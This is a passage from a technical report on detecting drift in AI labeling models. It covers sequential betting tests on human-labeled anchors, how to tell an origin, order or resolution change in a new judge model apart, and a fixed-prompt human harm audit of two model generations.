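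The monitor measures the evidence against "no change" as the winnings of an imaginary gambler, an approach that Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, call testing by betting. One gambler bets that scores have fallen and another that they have risen. Each starts with a stake of 1, and each anchor multiplies the stakes by

- 1 + λ·(q − g) for the bet on falling scores
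- 1 + λ·(g − q) for the bet on rising scores

Here λ is the size of the bet. The bet on falling scores gains when g is below q. In Li's data, this bet detects a harsher labeler, and the bet on rising scores detects a more lenient one. *Who Drifted* reverses the two in its wording, but the formula is clear. With harm labels, rising scores would mean a stricter labeler. Statisticians call such a running stake an e-process.

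The monitor sets λ from earlier anchors only, roughly as the average past deviation from the baseline divided by the average squared deviation. If past scores scatter evenly around the baseline, the bet stays close to zero. A cap on λ (2 when q is 0.5) keeps the stake from falling below zero.

Li runs both bets for each rubric, meaning each quality that the labeler scores, such as helpfulness. The alarm sounds when any stake reaches

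2R / α

where R is the number of rubrics and α is the accepted probability of ever giving a false alarm. With five rubrics and an α of 10%, the threshold is 100.

Suppose that a new labeler scores every anchor exactly 0.10 higher than the first one did, with no noise. The rescaled shift is 0.05. With λ fixed at 1, each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.05, so the evidence grows by 5% per anchor. The number of anchors needed to reach 100 is

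ln(100) / ln(1.05) ≈ 94

At one anchor for every five items, the alarm takes about 470 items. With the largest allowed bet of 2, it would take about 48 anchors. Real scores are noisy, though, and a large bet on a small shift loses a lot whenever an anchor happens to score the other way. The best bet is therefore smaller for smaller shifts. Halving the shift halves the best bet, and the evidence then grows only about a quarter as fast. Small shifts take far longer to detect than the noise-free example suggests.

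### Why repeated checking does not inflate false alarms

An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the auditor tests the data once. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies with no real effect in which a researcher checked the data 100 times, stopping at the first significant result. The researcher reported a false effect in 37.6% of them. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the rate can reach 100% if the data keep coming indefinitely. A drift audit can easily have the same problem. If a developer tests a new labeler at the 5% level in each of ten rounds, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

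The betting test avoids the problem because every bet is fair when the labeler is unchanged. The labeler's average g is still q, so the average multiplier is exactly 1, whatever the size of the bet. Suppose a gambler who starts with 1 had a 2% chance of ever reaching 100. Stopping at that moment would leave the gambler with at least 2 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of ever reaching 100 is therefore at most 1%. This result is Ville's inequality, and *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) uses it to build tests for averages of numbers within a fixed range, like those that Li tracks.

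Li runs ten bets at once on the five-rubric data. Each has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 by luck, so the chance that any of them does is at most 10%. Auditors can therefore check the results after every anchor and stop whenever they like. The drawback of this protection is its deliberately high threshold. The e-value procedure that Patra and Jha tested gave false positives in 2.2% of studies when its limit was 5%, which suggests that it was more cautious than necessary.

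The guarantee also requires an exact baseline. Li saved the first labeler's score for every anchor and reused those scores, so the baseline contained no error. A live model may score the same anchor differently on different days, so its baseline could be slightly wrong. The bets would then no longer be fair, and an unchanged labeler could eventually set off the alarm. Scoring each anchor many times at the start would reduce this error.

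### How well the monitor worked

Li tested the monitor on 1,498 items from each of two public datasets. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), people rated chatbot answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In TL;DR, from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people rated summaries on a seven-point scale for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. Neither dataset includes ratings of whether a response is harmful or unethical, so the experiments test the method but not its performance on ethics labels.

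Each run was a stream of 1,200 items in which the labeler changed at item 300, and Li repeated every condition 60 times. The first labeler was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li tried three kinds of change:

- In the lenient change, Gemini 3.5 Flash took over. Li calls this a version bump, but an appendix describes the replacement as a smaller model. Average scores rose by at most 0.072 on any rubric, and the score for correctness fell by 0.008.
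- In the harsh change, the same model received stricter instructions, including one to choose the lower score whenever it was torn between two. Helpfulness scores fell by 0.152 and overall summary scores by 0.230.
- In the artificial change, Li subtracted 0.25 from the scores and added noise.

The lenient change is the most relevant to slow drift because it was the smallest. The monitor's success depended heavily on the supply of anchors:

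| Anchors in the set | How often one was scored | Scorings after the change | Detected, HelpSteer2 | Detected, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 item in 20 | 45 | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | 1 item in 8 | about 112 | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | 1 item in 5 | 180 | 100% | 83% |

The poor result in the first row follows almost directly from the arithmetic. Even without noise, a shift of 0.072 and a constant bet of 2 would raise the stake to only about 23 after 45 scorings, well short of 100.

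Li changed the size of the set and the frequency of scoring together, so the table does not show which mattered more. The delays suggest that frequency did. After the artificial change on HelpSteer2, the typical alarm came after 420 items when one item in 20 was an anchor, and after 120 items when one in five was. The alarm therefore took 21 anchor scorings with the smaller set and 24 with the larger one. A larger set makes the result more representative, but evidence does not accumulate any faster.

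More frequent scoring costs very little. At the prices Li used, about 0.16 cents per call, the 240 anchor scorings in a full run would cost less than 40 cents. Most of the expense is the human labels, which a developer pays for once. A developer that knows when its labeler changes can score the whole set as soon as a new labeler is ready, and doesn't need to space out the anchors.

*Who Drifted* gives two figures for the best HelpSteer2 result. In one table, the monitor detects the lenient change in 60 of 60 runs, while another gives a rate of 0.97, or 58 of 60. The second table probably leaves out alarms raised before the labeler changed at item 300. The figures for a rival test fit this explanation, since Li reports that 16 of its 60 alarms came too early and its detection rate appears as 0.73, or 44 of 60. If so, the monitor raised an alarm in every run, but two of the alarms were false.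 When the labeler never changed, the monitor gave a false alarm in 2 of 60 runs on each dataset, within its 10% limit.

The comparison test was a z-test, which measures how many standard errors separate recent anchor scores from the baseline. Li repeated it at the 5% level after every new anchor, a procedure Li describes as standard industry practice. It gave false alarms on 75% of the unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of the unchanged TL;DR streams.

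Li also tried the Page–Hinkley test, which adds up deviations from an expected value. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, give this form for detecting a rise:

U(t) = max(0, U(t−1) + x(t) − μ − K)

Here x(t) is the latest measurement, μ is the expected value and K is a tolerance. The monitor raises an alarm when the running total U exceeds a chosen limit. Small deviations can add up only if they exceed K on average.

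Li set the limit using 60 separate streams in which nothing changed. The test then had a false alarm rate of 8% on HelpSteer2 and 3% on TL;DR. It detected the lenient change in only 8% of HelpSteer2 runs and 40% of TL;DR runs, and the harsh change in 65% of HelpSteer2 runs and all TL;DR runs. The low detection rates are probably due to the settings as well as the method, because Franck and colleagues note that charts of this type can be designed to detect small, persistent changes as quickly as possible.

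The 60 runs are also not fully independent, because Li scored each item once with each labeler and then drew different streams from the saved scores. The runs therefore show how reliably the monitor detects one particular change of model, not how it would perform across 60 different changes.

### Telling a changed labeler from a changed product

Li pairs the anchor test with a second monitor that looks for a decline in the product itself, meaning the system whose answers the labeler scores. An inexpensive model scores every new answer, and the main labeler scores a sample of them, 30% in the main configuration. A separate betting test covers each combination of topic and rubric, and sounds only when quality appears to fall. The two monitors together give one of three verdicts:

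1. If neither alarm sounds, the verdict is no change.
2. If the anchor alarm sounds before the product alarm, or no more than W items after it, the verdict is that the labeler changed. The same applies if only the anchor alarm sounds.
3. If the product alarm sounds and no anchor alarm follows within W items, the verdict is that the product changed.

The waiting period W is necessary because a harsher labeler also lowers the scores of new answers, and so can set off both alarms. If the anchor test responds too slowly, the monitor attributes the drop to the product. Li artificially changed the labeler and left the product unchanged. With 50 anchors and one scored for every 20 items, the monitor wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 58 of 60 TL;DR runs. With 200 anchors and one scored for every five items, it did so in no HelpSteer2 runs and 5 TL;DR runs.

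Waiting longer also reduced errors. Li combined the runs in which only the labeler changed with those in which the product also declined. After the harsh change, the monitor wrongly attributed the drift to the product alone in 29 of these 120 HelpSteer2 runs when W was 50 items, and in 10 when W was 300. On TL;DR, the errors fell from 5 to none. The text of *Who Drifted* gives this last result as 240 out of 240, but its table contains 120 such runs. The only drawback Li found was a later verdict.

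The lenient change was an easier test of attribution because it raised almost all scores, so it could hardly trigger the product alarm, which responds only to falling quality. This is a weakness of the design for harmlessness. A more lenient labeler would make a chatbot look safer and could hide a real decline in the chatbot's behavior without setting off the alarm.

When both the labeler and the product change, Li's rule counts "labeler" as the correct verdict, because nobody can trust the product scores until someone has checked the labeler. In a labeling loop, both may change in every round. The verdict would then be a reason to stop relying on the current harm rates, but it would not show whether the chatbot had also become worse.

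Li's anchor test also pools all topics, so a change confined to one topic is hard to detect. When Li confined a mild decline to one rubric on one topic, a version of the product monitor that pooled topics missed it in every run at each of three sampling rates, while the version with separate tests detected it in 73% of runs at the highest rate. Separate anchor tests for six topics would raise the threshold from 100 to 600 and leave each test with about a sixth of the anchors, so they would need many more anchors to work as quickly as the pooled test.

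### What the human labels add

The human labels have less influence on the alarm than the design suggests. The monitor compares the new labeler's average gap with the first labeler's average gap on the same anchors. The difference between them is

(new scores − human labels) − (first scores − human labels)

where each term is an average over the anchor set. The human labels cancel out, so the alarm depends only on how far the new labeler has moved from the first one. This is a baseline comparison, and the human labels serve mainly to reduce noise, because they account for some of the variation between anchors.

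*Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) reversed this approach, comparing human reviewers at a machine learning conference with a frozen AI rater that scored the same papers, to see whether the reviewers' preferences had changed over the years. Systematic errors in the frozen rater would not invalidate the comparison if they were the same every year. The method could not establish whether any change in preferences was an improvement.

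Li's alarm cannot distinguish drift from improvement either. If the first labeler marked 8 percentage points more anchors as harmful than people did, and its successor marks only 3 points more, the alarm may sound even though the labeler has moved closer to people. An auditor has to compare the gaps to see whether they shrank, which is probably an improvement, or grew, say from 8 points to 13, which may be drift. That judgment depends entirely on the quality of the human labels.

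The average gap can also be small even when many individual scores change. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave identical verbosity scores to only 63% of HelpSteer2 items, although the average differed by just 0.072. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that after one model update, a labeler gave almost every item the same score. Even a change that extreme could leave the average similar.

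### Choosing and labeling the anchors

For harmlessness, developers would want different anchors from the convenient datasets Li used. Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer2 to train reward models, which benefit from clear labels. At least three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly about its helpfulness. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most, then removed about 10% of the samples because their ratings still differed too much.

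A drift audit needs some of those disputed items. A labeler that becomes slightly stricter will probably still approve a cake recipe and reject a bomb recipe, and change its answers first on borderline cases. *AURA-Eval* (2026) compared the majority verdict of five AI judges with human labels on 84 items about the safety of an AI agent's actions. The verdict matched the human label on 37 of the 38 items where the judges were unanimous, but on only 29 of the 46 where they were split. An anchor set of only clear cases could therefore show nearly perfect agreement even if the labeler's standard had moved on difficult ones.

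Harmful responses may also be too rare in a random sample. If 2% of ordinary responses are harmful, a random set of 200 anchors will contain about four. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) included extra examples of rare categories in their test sets for judging AI news answers. An auditor who does this has to weight the items when estimating the shift on ordinary data.

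The instructions for human raters need testing before the main labeling begins. *Thomson* (2026), a report on developing AI models for national use, recommends a trial round in which raters label the same items separately, discuss their disagreements and revise the guidelines. After the full labeling, only disputed items go back for discussion. Goldfarb and colleagues required a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two experts reached 0.72 when judging whether answers were politically neutral, but only 0.65 when judging which way they leaned.

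Goldfarb and colleagues had a senior expert settle most disagreements, with a larger group voting on the deepest ones. This gives each item a single answer, but as they acknowledge, it also removes ambiguity that may be meaningful. Keeping the individual votes would be better for ethics labels. Li's formula doesn't require a yes-or-no label, so if seven of ten people call a response harmful, h can be 0.7, and an auditor can check whether a new labeler has become more certain than people are.

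### How resetting the baseline hides slow drift

All of Li's changes happened at once, at item 300. Drift over training rounds would be gradual, which makes the choice of baseline critical. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of changing data in online retail, uses both a fixed reference, as in a baseline comparison, and a moving one, as in an adjacent comparison.

Suppose that the labeler's scores rise by half a percentage point in each round, and that each new labeler scores 200 anchors. In a noise-free case with a constant bet of 1, the evidence develops as follows:

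| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the first baseline | Alarm in round 4 |
| Reset the baseline each round but carry the evidence forward | Alarm in round 10 |
| Reset both the baseline and the evidence each round | Evidence reaches only 1.65 each time, so there is never an alarm |

With the first baseline, each round adds a larger shift than the last, so the evidence grows faster over time. Noise would slow all three methods, but a full reset would still discard any accumulated evidence.

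Teams have understandable reasons to reset the baseline. After an alarm, they may accept the new labeler and want the alarm to stop. Li advises refreshing the anchors periodically in case human standards have changed, which also resets the baseline. Each reset treats the current labeler as correct by definition. A developer can limit the damage by keeping the first labeler's scores permanently and recording the size of the shift at every reset, so the shifts can be added up later.

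Software can also reset a baseline without anyone deciding to. Franck and colleagues found that Page–Hinkley tests for changing data usually set μ to the average of all measurements so far, rather than to a fixed target. Under steady drift, that average lies about halfway between the starting level and the current one, so the test measures only about half the shift. If the average covers only recent measurements, it follows the drift more closely, and its difference from the current level may never exceed the tolerance K.

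Even with a fixed baseline, Li's monitor can be slow to respond to a shift that follows hundreds of unchanged scores, because its bets depend on the average of past anchors. Li's runs had only about 60 anchors before the change. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) avoids this delay by starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of them reaches the threshold. But each new test adds another chance of a false alarm, so a monitor that runs indefinitely will probably raise one eventually. Its designers can limit how often false alarms occur, but they lose Li's guarantee that the chance of any false alarm over the monitor's whole life is at most 10%.

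### When anchors leak into training

An anchor set can detect drift only while the labeler has not memorized the human labels. If the anchors and their labels enter the training data, the labeler may reproduce those labels while its standard drifts on other items.

This is a realistic danger for any public dataset. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four publicly available base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants). The researchers gave each model a question from a public test and let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the items in the programming test HumanEval, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked all leaked items as wrong, ERNIE's average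 over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

HelpSteer2 is public and is meant to train models that score answers, so a future labeler could easily have learned from it. Goldfarb and colleagues publish their standards and methods but keep their test items secret. A labeling loop needs more than secrecy from the public, because the labeler scores the anchors again in every round. If those records end up among the ordinary labels, the developer will train the next labeler on the items meant to test it. The anchors therefore need a separate store and a filter that removes copies from all training data.

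Leakage might set off Li's alarm once. If the first labeler scored 8 points too high on average and a later one has memorized the human labels, the gap falls to zero and the monitor registers a large change, which a team could easily mistake for an improvement. If the first labeler's errors already averaged to zero, the alarm would not go off. Agreement on individual anchors is a better warning sign, because a sudden rise to nearly 100% on disputed items is hard to explain without leakage.

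A developer can also test for leakage with new items that resemble the anchors. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the coding agent Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of a set of familiar tasks, but 68.0% after small changes to their requirements or starting code. A labeler that agrees with people much more often on old anchors than on similar new ones may have seen the old ones in training. The developer can have the same people label a second set at the start, then withhold it from all labelers until someone suspects a leak.

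## What changes when one labeling model replaces another

When an anchor alarm shows that a new labeler's average score has moved, the developer still has to decide how to respond. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, an October 2026 study by Guijia Zhang and Harry Yang, divides such changes into three kinds, each with its own remedy. The whole scale can move (a change of origin), the order of the items can change (a change of order), or the scores can stop distinguishing between items (a change of resolution).

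### Origin, order and resolution

In this invented example, a labeler scores five chatbot responses for harm from 0 to 10, and its owner treats a score of 6 or more as harmful.

| Response | Old labeler | New labeler, origin change | New labeler, order change | New labeler, resolution change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on treating a cold | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Frank answer about drug doses | 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
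| Overview of how locks are picked | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Crude insult | 7 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Instructions for poisoning someone | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Average | 5.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

- After an origin change, the developer can calibrate, which here means subtracting one point from each new score or raising the cutoff to 7.
- After an order change, the developer should have the new labeler rescore every item that will be compared, or keep the old labeler. Subtracting a constant would not put the insult back above the answer about doses.
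- After a resolution change, the developer should withhold the new labeler. Four very different responses now have the same score, and no adjustment can separate them.

Only the origin change changes the average. The order change leaves the number of harmful labels at two, although one of them now belongs to a different response.

Zhang and Yang describe a score with a simple formula, in which a stands for the constant:

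score = g( w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + a )

Each z is the labeler's assessment of one quality, such as danger or rudeness, and each w is the weight the labeler gives that quality. The function g turns the total into a score. An origin change moves a, an order change alters the relative weights, and a resolution change flattens g.

The formula also shows why calibration can't undo an order change. Suppose one response scores 4 for danger and 1 for rudeness, and another scores 1 and 4. With equal weights of 1, both total 5. If the new labeler doubles the weight on danger, the totals become 9 and 6. Because the old totals are identical, no rule that uses only those totals can convert them to 9 and 6.

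### Results for three pairs of models

The test items came from *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructed research proposals from submissions to a machine learning conference and kept the reviewers' scores for soundness. Zhang and Yang froze 348 of these proposals. They used 48 as anchors (12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary). The other 300 formed a wider pool, chosen without regard to flaws.

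The researchers compared neighboring versions from three families of open models, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. Because anyone can download these models, they could keep exact copies and give old and new versions the same instructions. They registered their prompts and main analyses before each stage, and published all 14,882 model calls.

The table gives shifts in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between proposals. Kendall's τ measures agreement on order, from 1 for the same order to 0 for no relation. The last column is the share of the old version's top 30% of proposals that the new version replaced.

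| Replacement | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Kendall's τ | Top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

Some disagreement about order is noise, since the same model ranks proposals differently when it scores them again. When the two Qwen versions were each compared with their own reruns, τ was 0.70 and 0.68, not much higher than the 0.61 between versions. Zhang and Yang therefore treat the difference between the Qwen versions as mainly an origin change. For Gemma, the rerun figures were 0.70 and 0.82, against 0.51 between versions, which suggests that the order really changed.

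That change was probably an improvement. Gemma 4 separated sound anchors from flawed ones much better than Gemma 3 did, and its pool scores correlated at 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models. A developer might well want to adopt Gemma 4, but could not then compare its scores with Gemma 3's old scores.

### How an average can hide a collapse

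Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of the pool proposals the same score. Its average moved by 0.45 standard deviations, not much more than Qwen's 0.33, so a developer who looked only at averages might calibrate both models the same way. Calibrating Mistral this way would move almost every proposal from one shared score to another.

The new version's ranking was also close to useless. Choosing 30% of the proposals at random would replace about 70% of the old selection, and Mistral 3.2 replaced 59%. The 59% figure deserves little weight, because Zhang and Yang's separate comparison with reruns implies about 34% for Mistral and 52% for Gemma. Mistral's rate probably depends heavily on how the researchers broke the many tied scores.

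The model could still read the proposals. It wrote a specific justification for each one, and when the researchers asked it only to list defects, it found slightly more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones, whereas its predecessor found slightly fewer. It failed when turning its assessment into a number. A harmlessness labeler could fail in the same way, and a developer who spot-checked its explanations would see nothing wrong.

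Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning helped somewhat. On the anchors, the share of proposals with the most common score fell from 90% to 65%, though the scores were still much less spread out than the old version's. The same model's scores did not collapse on 48 pieces of computer code, where only 31% received the most common score. A labeler can therefore work well with one set of instructions or one type of item and fail with another.

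### When anchors misstate the shift

Gemma's shift toward strictness was 0.30 on the anchors but only 0.11 on the pool, where the margin of error included zero. The shift depended on the quality of the proposal. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the third of pool proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the top third.

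An average over such different shifts depends on the mix of items. If half of a set came from the bottom third and a quarter from each of the others, the average shift would be

0.5 × 0.80 − 0.25 × 0.20 − 0.25 × 0.43 ≈ 0.24

With equal shares, it would be about 0.06. The same two models would appear to differ four times as much on one set as on the other. Zhang and Yang deliberately included flawed proposals among their anchors, which may explain part of the overstatement. They also measured each shift relative to the spread of scores in its own set, so the anchor and pool figures are on slightly different scales.

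Anchors can also understate the change between models. When Zhang and Yang compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the newer model was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the anchors and 0.73 stricter on the pool. The two models gave different pass-or-fail verdicts on 12.5% of the anchor proposals and 33% of the pool proposals.

A useful anchor set for harmlessness differs from ordinary traffic by design, so the shift in its scores may not match the shift on ordinary traffic. A new labeler might be stricter than the old one on borderline responses and more lenient on severe ones, so its owner should report the shift for each group as well as the average weighted to match ordinary traffic. If scores on a fresh random sample of ordinary responses shift by a different amount than that average, the anchors are unrepresentative in some other way.

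### Whether shared facts close the gap

A new labeler may score items differently because it has more factual knowledge. For example, it might identify a dangerous chemical that its predecessor did not. If knowledge accounts for the whole difference, giving both models the same facts should make their scores converge.

Zhang and Yang tested this with the Qwen and Gemma pairs. A separate model wrote five or six neutral facts about each proposal, such as which datasets it would use, and the old and new models in each pair received the same list. The gap between old and new narrowed by only 0.06 standard deviations, which was within the margin of error.

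The researchers also tried a placebo, a list of general statements about the research field with no information about the proposal. It narrowed the gap by 0.17 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.11 for Gemma, in both cases more than the real facts did. Without the placebo, they might have credited the facts with an effect that came from adding any list.

The neutral facts covered only about 5% of the problems that reviewers had found, which limits what the test can show. Lists of actual defects covered 29% and narrowed the gap for Qwen, but a planned repeat with Mistral found no benefit. The researchers did not try facts written by experts. Differences in knowledge could matter more in harmlessness labeling than they did for research proposals, because a single fact, such as whether two cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed, can settle the question.

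Misleading evidence also affected Qwen's two versions differently. When the researchers attached a list of defects from a different proposal to sound proposals, the old version lowered its scores by 0.95 points and the new one by 0.30. Changing the labeler can alter how much an authoritative but irrelevant comment sways the labels, and anchors without such comments would not reveal this change.

### An audit of about 200 calls

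Zhang and Yang propose that developers check a new labeler on anchors before using it. Scoring 48 anchors twice with both the old and the new labeler takes 192 calls. The developer then works through three checks in order:

1. Resolution: if more than half the scores have the same value, or the new labeler barely separates good anchors from flawed ones, do not deploy it. The threshold for separation is a difference of 0.30 standard deviations.
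2. Order: if the old and new labelers agree less about order than each does with its own rerun, rescore the items or keep the old labeler.
3. Origin: if more than 10% of the anchors receive a different pass-or-fail decision, calibrate the scores on the anchors.

The sequence prevents a developer from calibrating scores that no longer carry any information. The share of identical scores was a more reliable sign of resolution than the separation threshold, which detected Mistral's collapse only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly resampled the anchors.

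For working labelers, about 24 anchors were usually enough to reproduce the full set's diagnosis, provided they included both sound and flawed proposals. When the researchers drew eight anchors without regard to quality, 62% of the draws contained only one type, which made the separation check impossible for those draws.

Zhang and Yang settled on the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tested them on two new pairs. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the audit recommended calibration, which reduced pass-or-fail disagreement on the pool from 33% to 19%. The audit also recommended calibration for two DeepSeek models, the more capable of which was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient, but they did not test that recommendation on the pool.

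These tests used only the thresholds for resolution and origin. Applying the order check strictly would have led to a recommendation to rescore for both the GPT pair and Qwen. For the GPT pair, this is because the two versions had a lower τ with each other (0.85) than with their own reruns (0.89 and 0.92). The check also needs a minimum difference, or it will treat very small changes in order like large ones.

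### Applying this to ethics labels

All of Zhang and Yang's items were research proposals or computer code, so applying their results to ethics labels is an inference. The three kinds of change could affect any labeler that gives scores, but their sizes and directions may be quite different for ethics labels. They differed even within the study. On code, Qwen's shift toward leniency was too small to distinguish from zero, while Mistral's grew to 0.79 standard deviations.

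The effect of replacing a labeler also depends on the format of the labels. In Constitutional AI, a labeler chooses the less harmful of two responses. A labeler that became equally stricter about both would usually make the same choice, so an origin change would do little damage. An order change could reverse the choice and train the next model toward the opposite preference. If a developer removes every response above a fixed harm score, an origin change alters which responses stay in the training data.

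The resolution check needs adjusting for yes-or-no labels, because if 95% of ordinary responses are harmless, a good labeler will give most of them the same label. An auditor could look at the labeler's probabilities instead, or check whether it still separates items that people consider clearly harmful from those they consider clearly harmless.

Each pair in the study also covers only one replacement, and the experiment did not train the new versions on the old versions' scores. The results show how much a labeler can change in one replacement, but they cannot be used to estimate the carry-over factor ρ.

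### Newer models do not all move the same way

Drift builds up fastest when every model replacement shifts the labels in the same direction. Among Zhang and Yang's five model pairs, the newer or more capable model was clearly more lenient in the Qwen and DeepSeek pairs and clearly stricter in the GPT pair.

Ratings can also reverse direction over a longer sequence of models. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) had nine models rate how much generative AI could speed up 44 work tasks in 25 groups of occupations. The average rating from OpenAI's models rose from 0.35 to 0.46 over successive versions, then returned to 0.35. Google's fell from 0.40 to 0.38 and then to 0.29. Comparing only OpenAI's first and last models would miss the rise. These were separate commercial models, not rounds of a labeling loop, so a loop with a steady bias could behave differently.

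A more capable model does not necessarily agree more closely with people. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research and kept 92 pairs on which the researchers were confident. The paper estimates that another researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

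With only 92 pairs, the standard error for a model that guesses is about 5 percentage points, so even a score of 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The gap between the models and the experts is clearer than any difference between the models.

### Separating a new model from new rules

Developers often change the labeler and its written rules at the same time, and either change alone can have a large effect. When Henseke and colleagues kept the model fixed but raised the time saving that counted as meaningful from 25% to 50%, the share of British jobs with a rating above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%. When they kept the rules fixed and changed the model, that share ranged from under 0.1% to 38%.

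A two-by-two design separates the two effects. The developer has both the old and the new labeler score the same items under both the old and the new rules. Here is an example with invented rates of harmful labels:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old labeler | 20% | 15% |
| New labeler | 23% | 16% |

Under the old rules, the new labeler is 3 points stricter than the old one, but the relaxed rules hide that increase. Someone who saw only the rates before and after the update would see a fall from 20% to 16%, which would look like the intended result if the company had meant to relax its rules.

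The full change breaks down as follows:

- Changing only the labeler adds 3 points.
- Changing only the rules removes 5 points.
- Changing both removes a further 2 points, because the new labeler responds more strongly to the new rules than the old labeler does.

The sum is 3 − 5 − 2 = −4 points. Statisticians call the last term, −2, an interaction. The effect of the new labeler depends on the rules, since it is 3 points stricter under the old rules but only 1 point stricter under the new ones. An auditor should record both figures, because the first measures how the labeler has changed on the earlier standard and the second is more relevant to labels that the company will produce from now on.

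The interaction is also the hardest part to measure, because it combines the noise from all four rates. With 1,000 separate items in each cell, its standard error would be about 2.4 points, so a measured interaction of 2 points could easily be noise. Using the same items in all four cells usually reduces the noise.

The developer has to keep the old labeler usable, which may be impossible if another company runs it and later retires it. Both labelers should also get exactly the same text for each set of rules, because in the study by Henseke and colleagues, small changes to the instructions disturbed the ranking of tasks about as much as switching between OpenAI models did. Testing a second wording of each set would show whether an apparent difference between the labelers depends on the phrasing, as Mistral's collapse partly did.

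People must still decide whether the extra 3 points are drift or an improvement, by applying the old rules to the items on which the two labelers disagree. The developer can use frozen human labels for this if the raters followed those rules. To check labels against the new rules, the developer needs new human labels, because a response that was correctly labeled harmful under the old policy may now be acceptable.

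## Human harm ratings of two model generations on the same 726 prompts

Developers can also look for drift in trained chatbots with a fixed-prompt audit, in which they put the same questions to each new model and ask people how harmful the answers are. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports such an audit of two generations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba.

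### Frozen prompts, new responses

The 726 prompts came from 26 red teamers, people who try to provoke models into harmful answers. The prompts asked for help with illegal activities (334), unethical activities (256) or disinformation (136). Half were text only. The other half combined text with an image, and each had a text-only counterpart that used the same strategy.

The researchers sent every prompt to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus in the first phase, and to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni in the second. Raters scored each response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had written it. If the model had simply declined to answer, they also marked the response as a default refusal.

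Seventeen people gave 47,408 ratings in the first phase, and 12 people gave 34,848 in the second. The total of 82,256 is less informative than it looks, because each response received 12 to 17 ratings and any comparison between the generations depends on only 29 people.

Using the same prompts rules out the explanation that users asked the newer models worse questions. But people still have to judge the new responses, and a change in the raters can look like a change in the models.

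### Adjusting for harsh raters and hard prompts

Some people call almost everything harmful, and some prompts draw harmful answers from almost any model. Ford and colleagues used a mixed model, a statistical method that estimates these influences together. In simplified form, for any point k on the scale,

log-odds of a rating above k = model + prompt + rater − threshold for k

Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of such a rating. The full version also includes the prompt's format, which can affect each model differently, and the rater's age group and gender.

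The prompt and rater terms are random intercepts. Each rater gets an adjustment, which is positive for someone who scores the same responses as more harmful than other raters do. Each prompt gets an adjustment in the same way. The method assumes that these adjustments scatter around zero, and it shrinks extreme ones that are based on little data.

The adjustments varied more across prompts (standard deviation 1.52) than across raters (0.60). A rater one standard deviation harsher than average had about 1.8 times an average rater's odds of giving a rating above any given point on the scale. By contrast, *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025) used the same kind of adjustment for people grading computer code and found negligible differences in severity between them.

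The fitting procedure for the harm ratings did not fully converge, so the exact estimates need some caution.

### Two panels with no one in common

Nobody appears to have served on both panels. Ford and colleagues do not say so directly, but their analysis of refusals includes 29 participants, which is the first panel's 17 plus the second panel's 12. The second panel did not re-rate old responses either, since its 34,848 ratings equal exactly 12 people each rating the 2,904 new responses.

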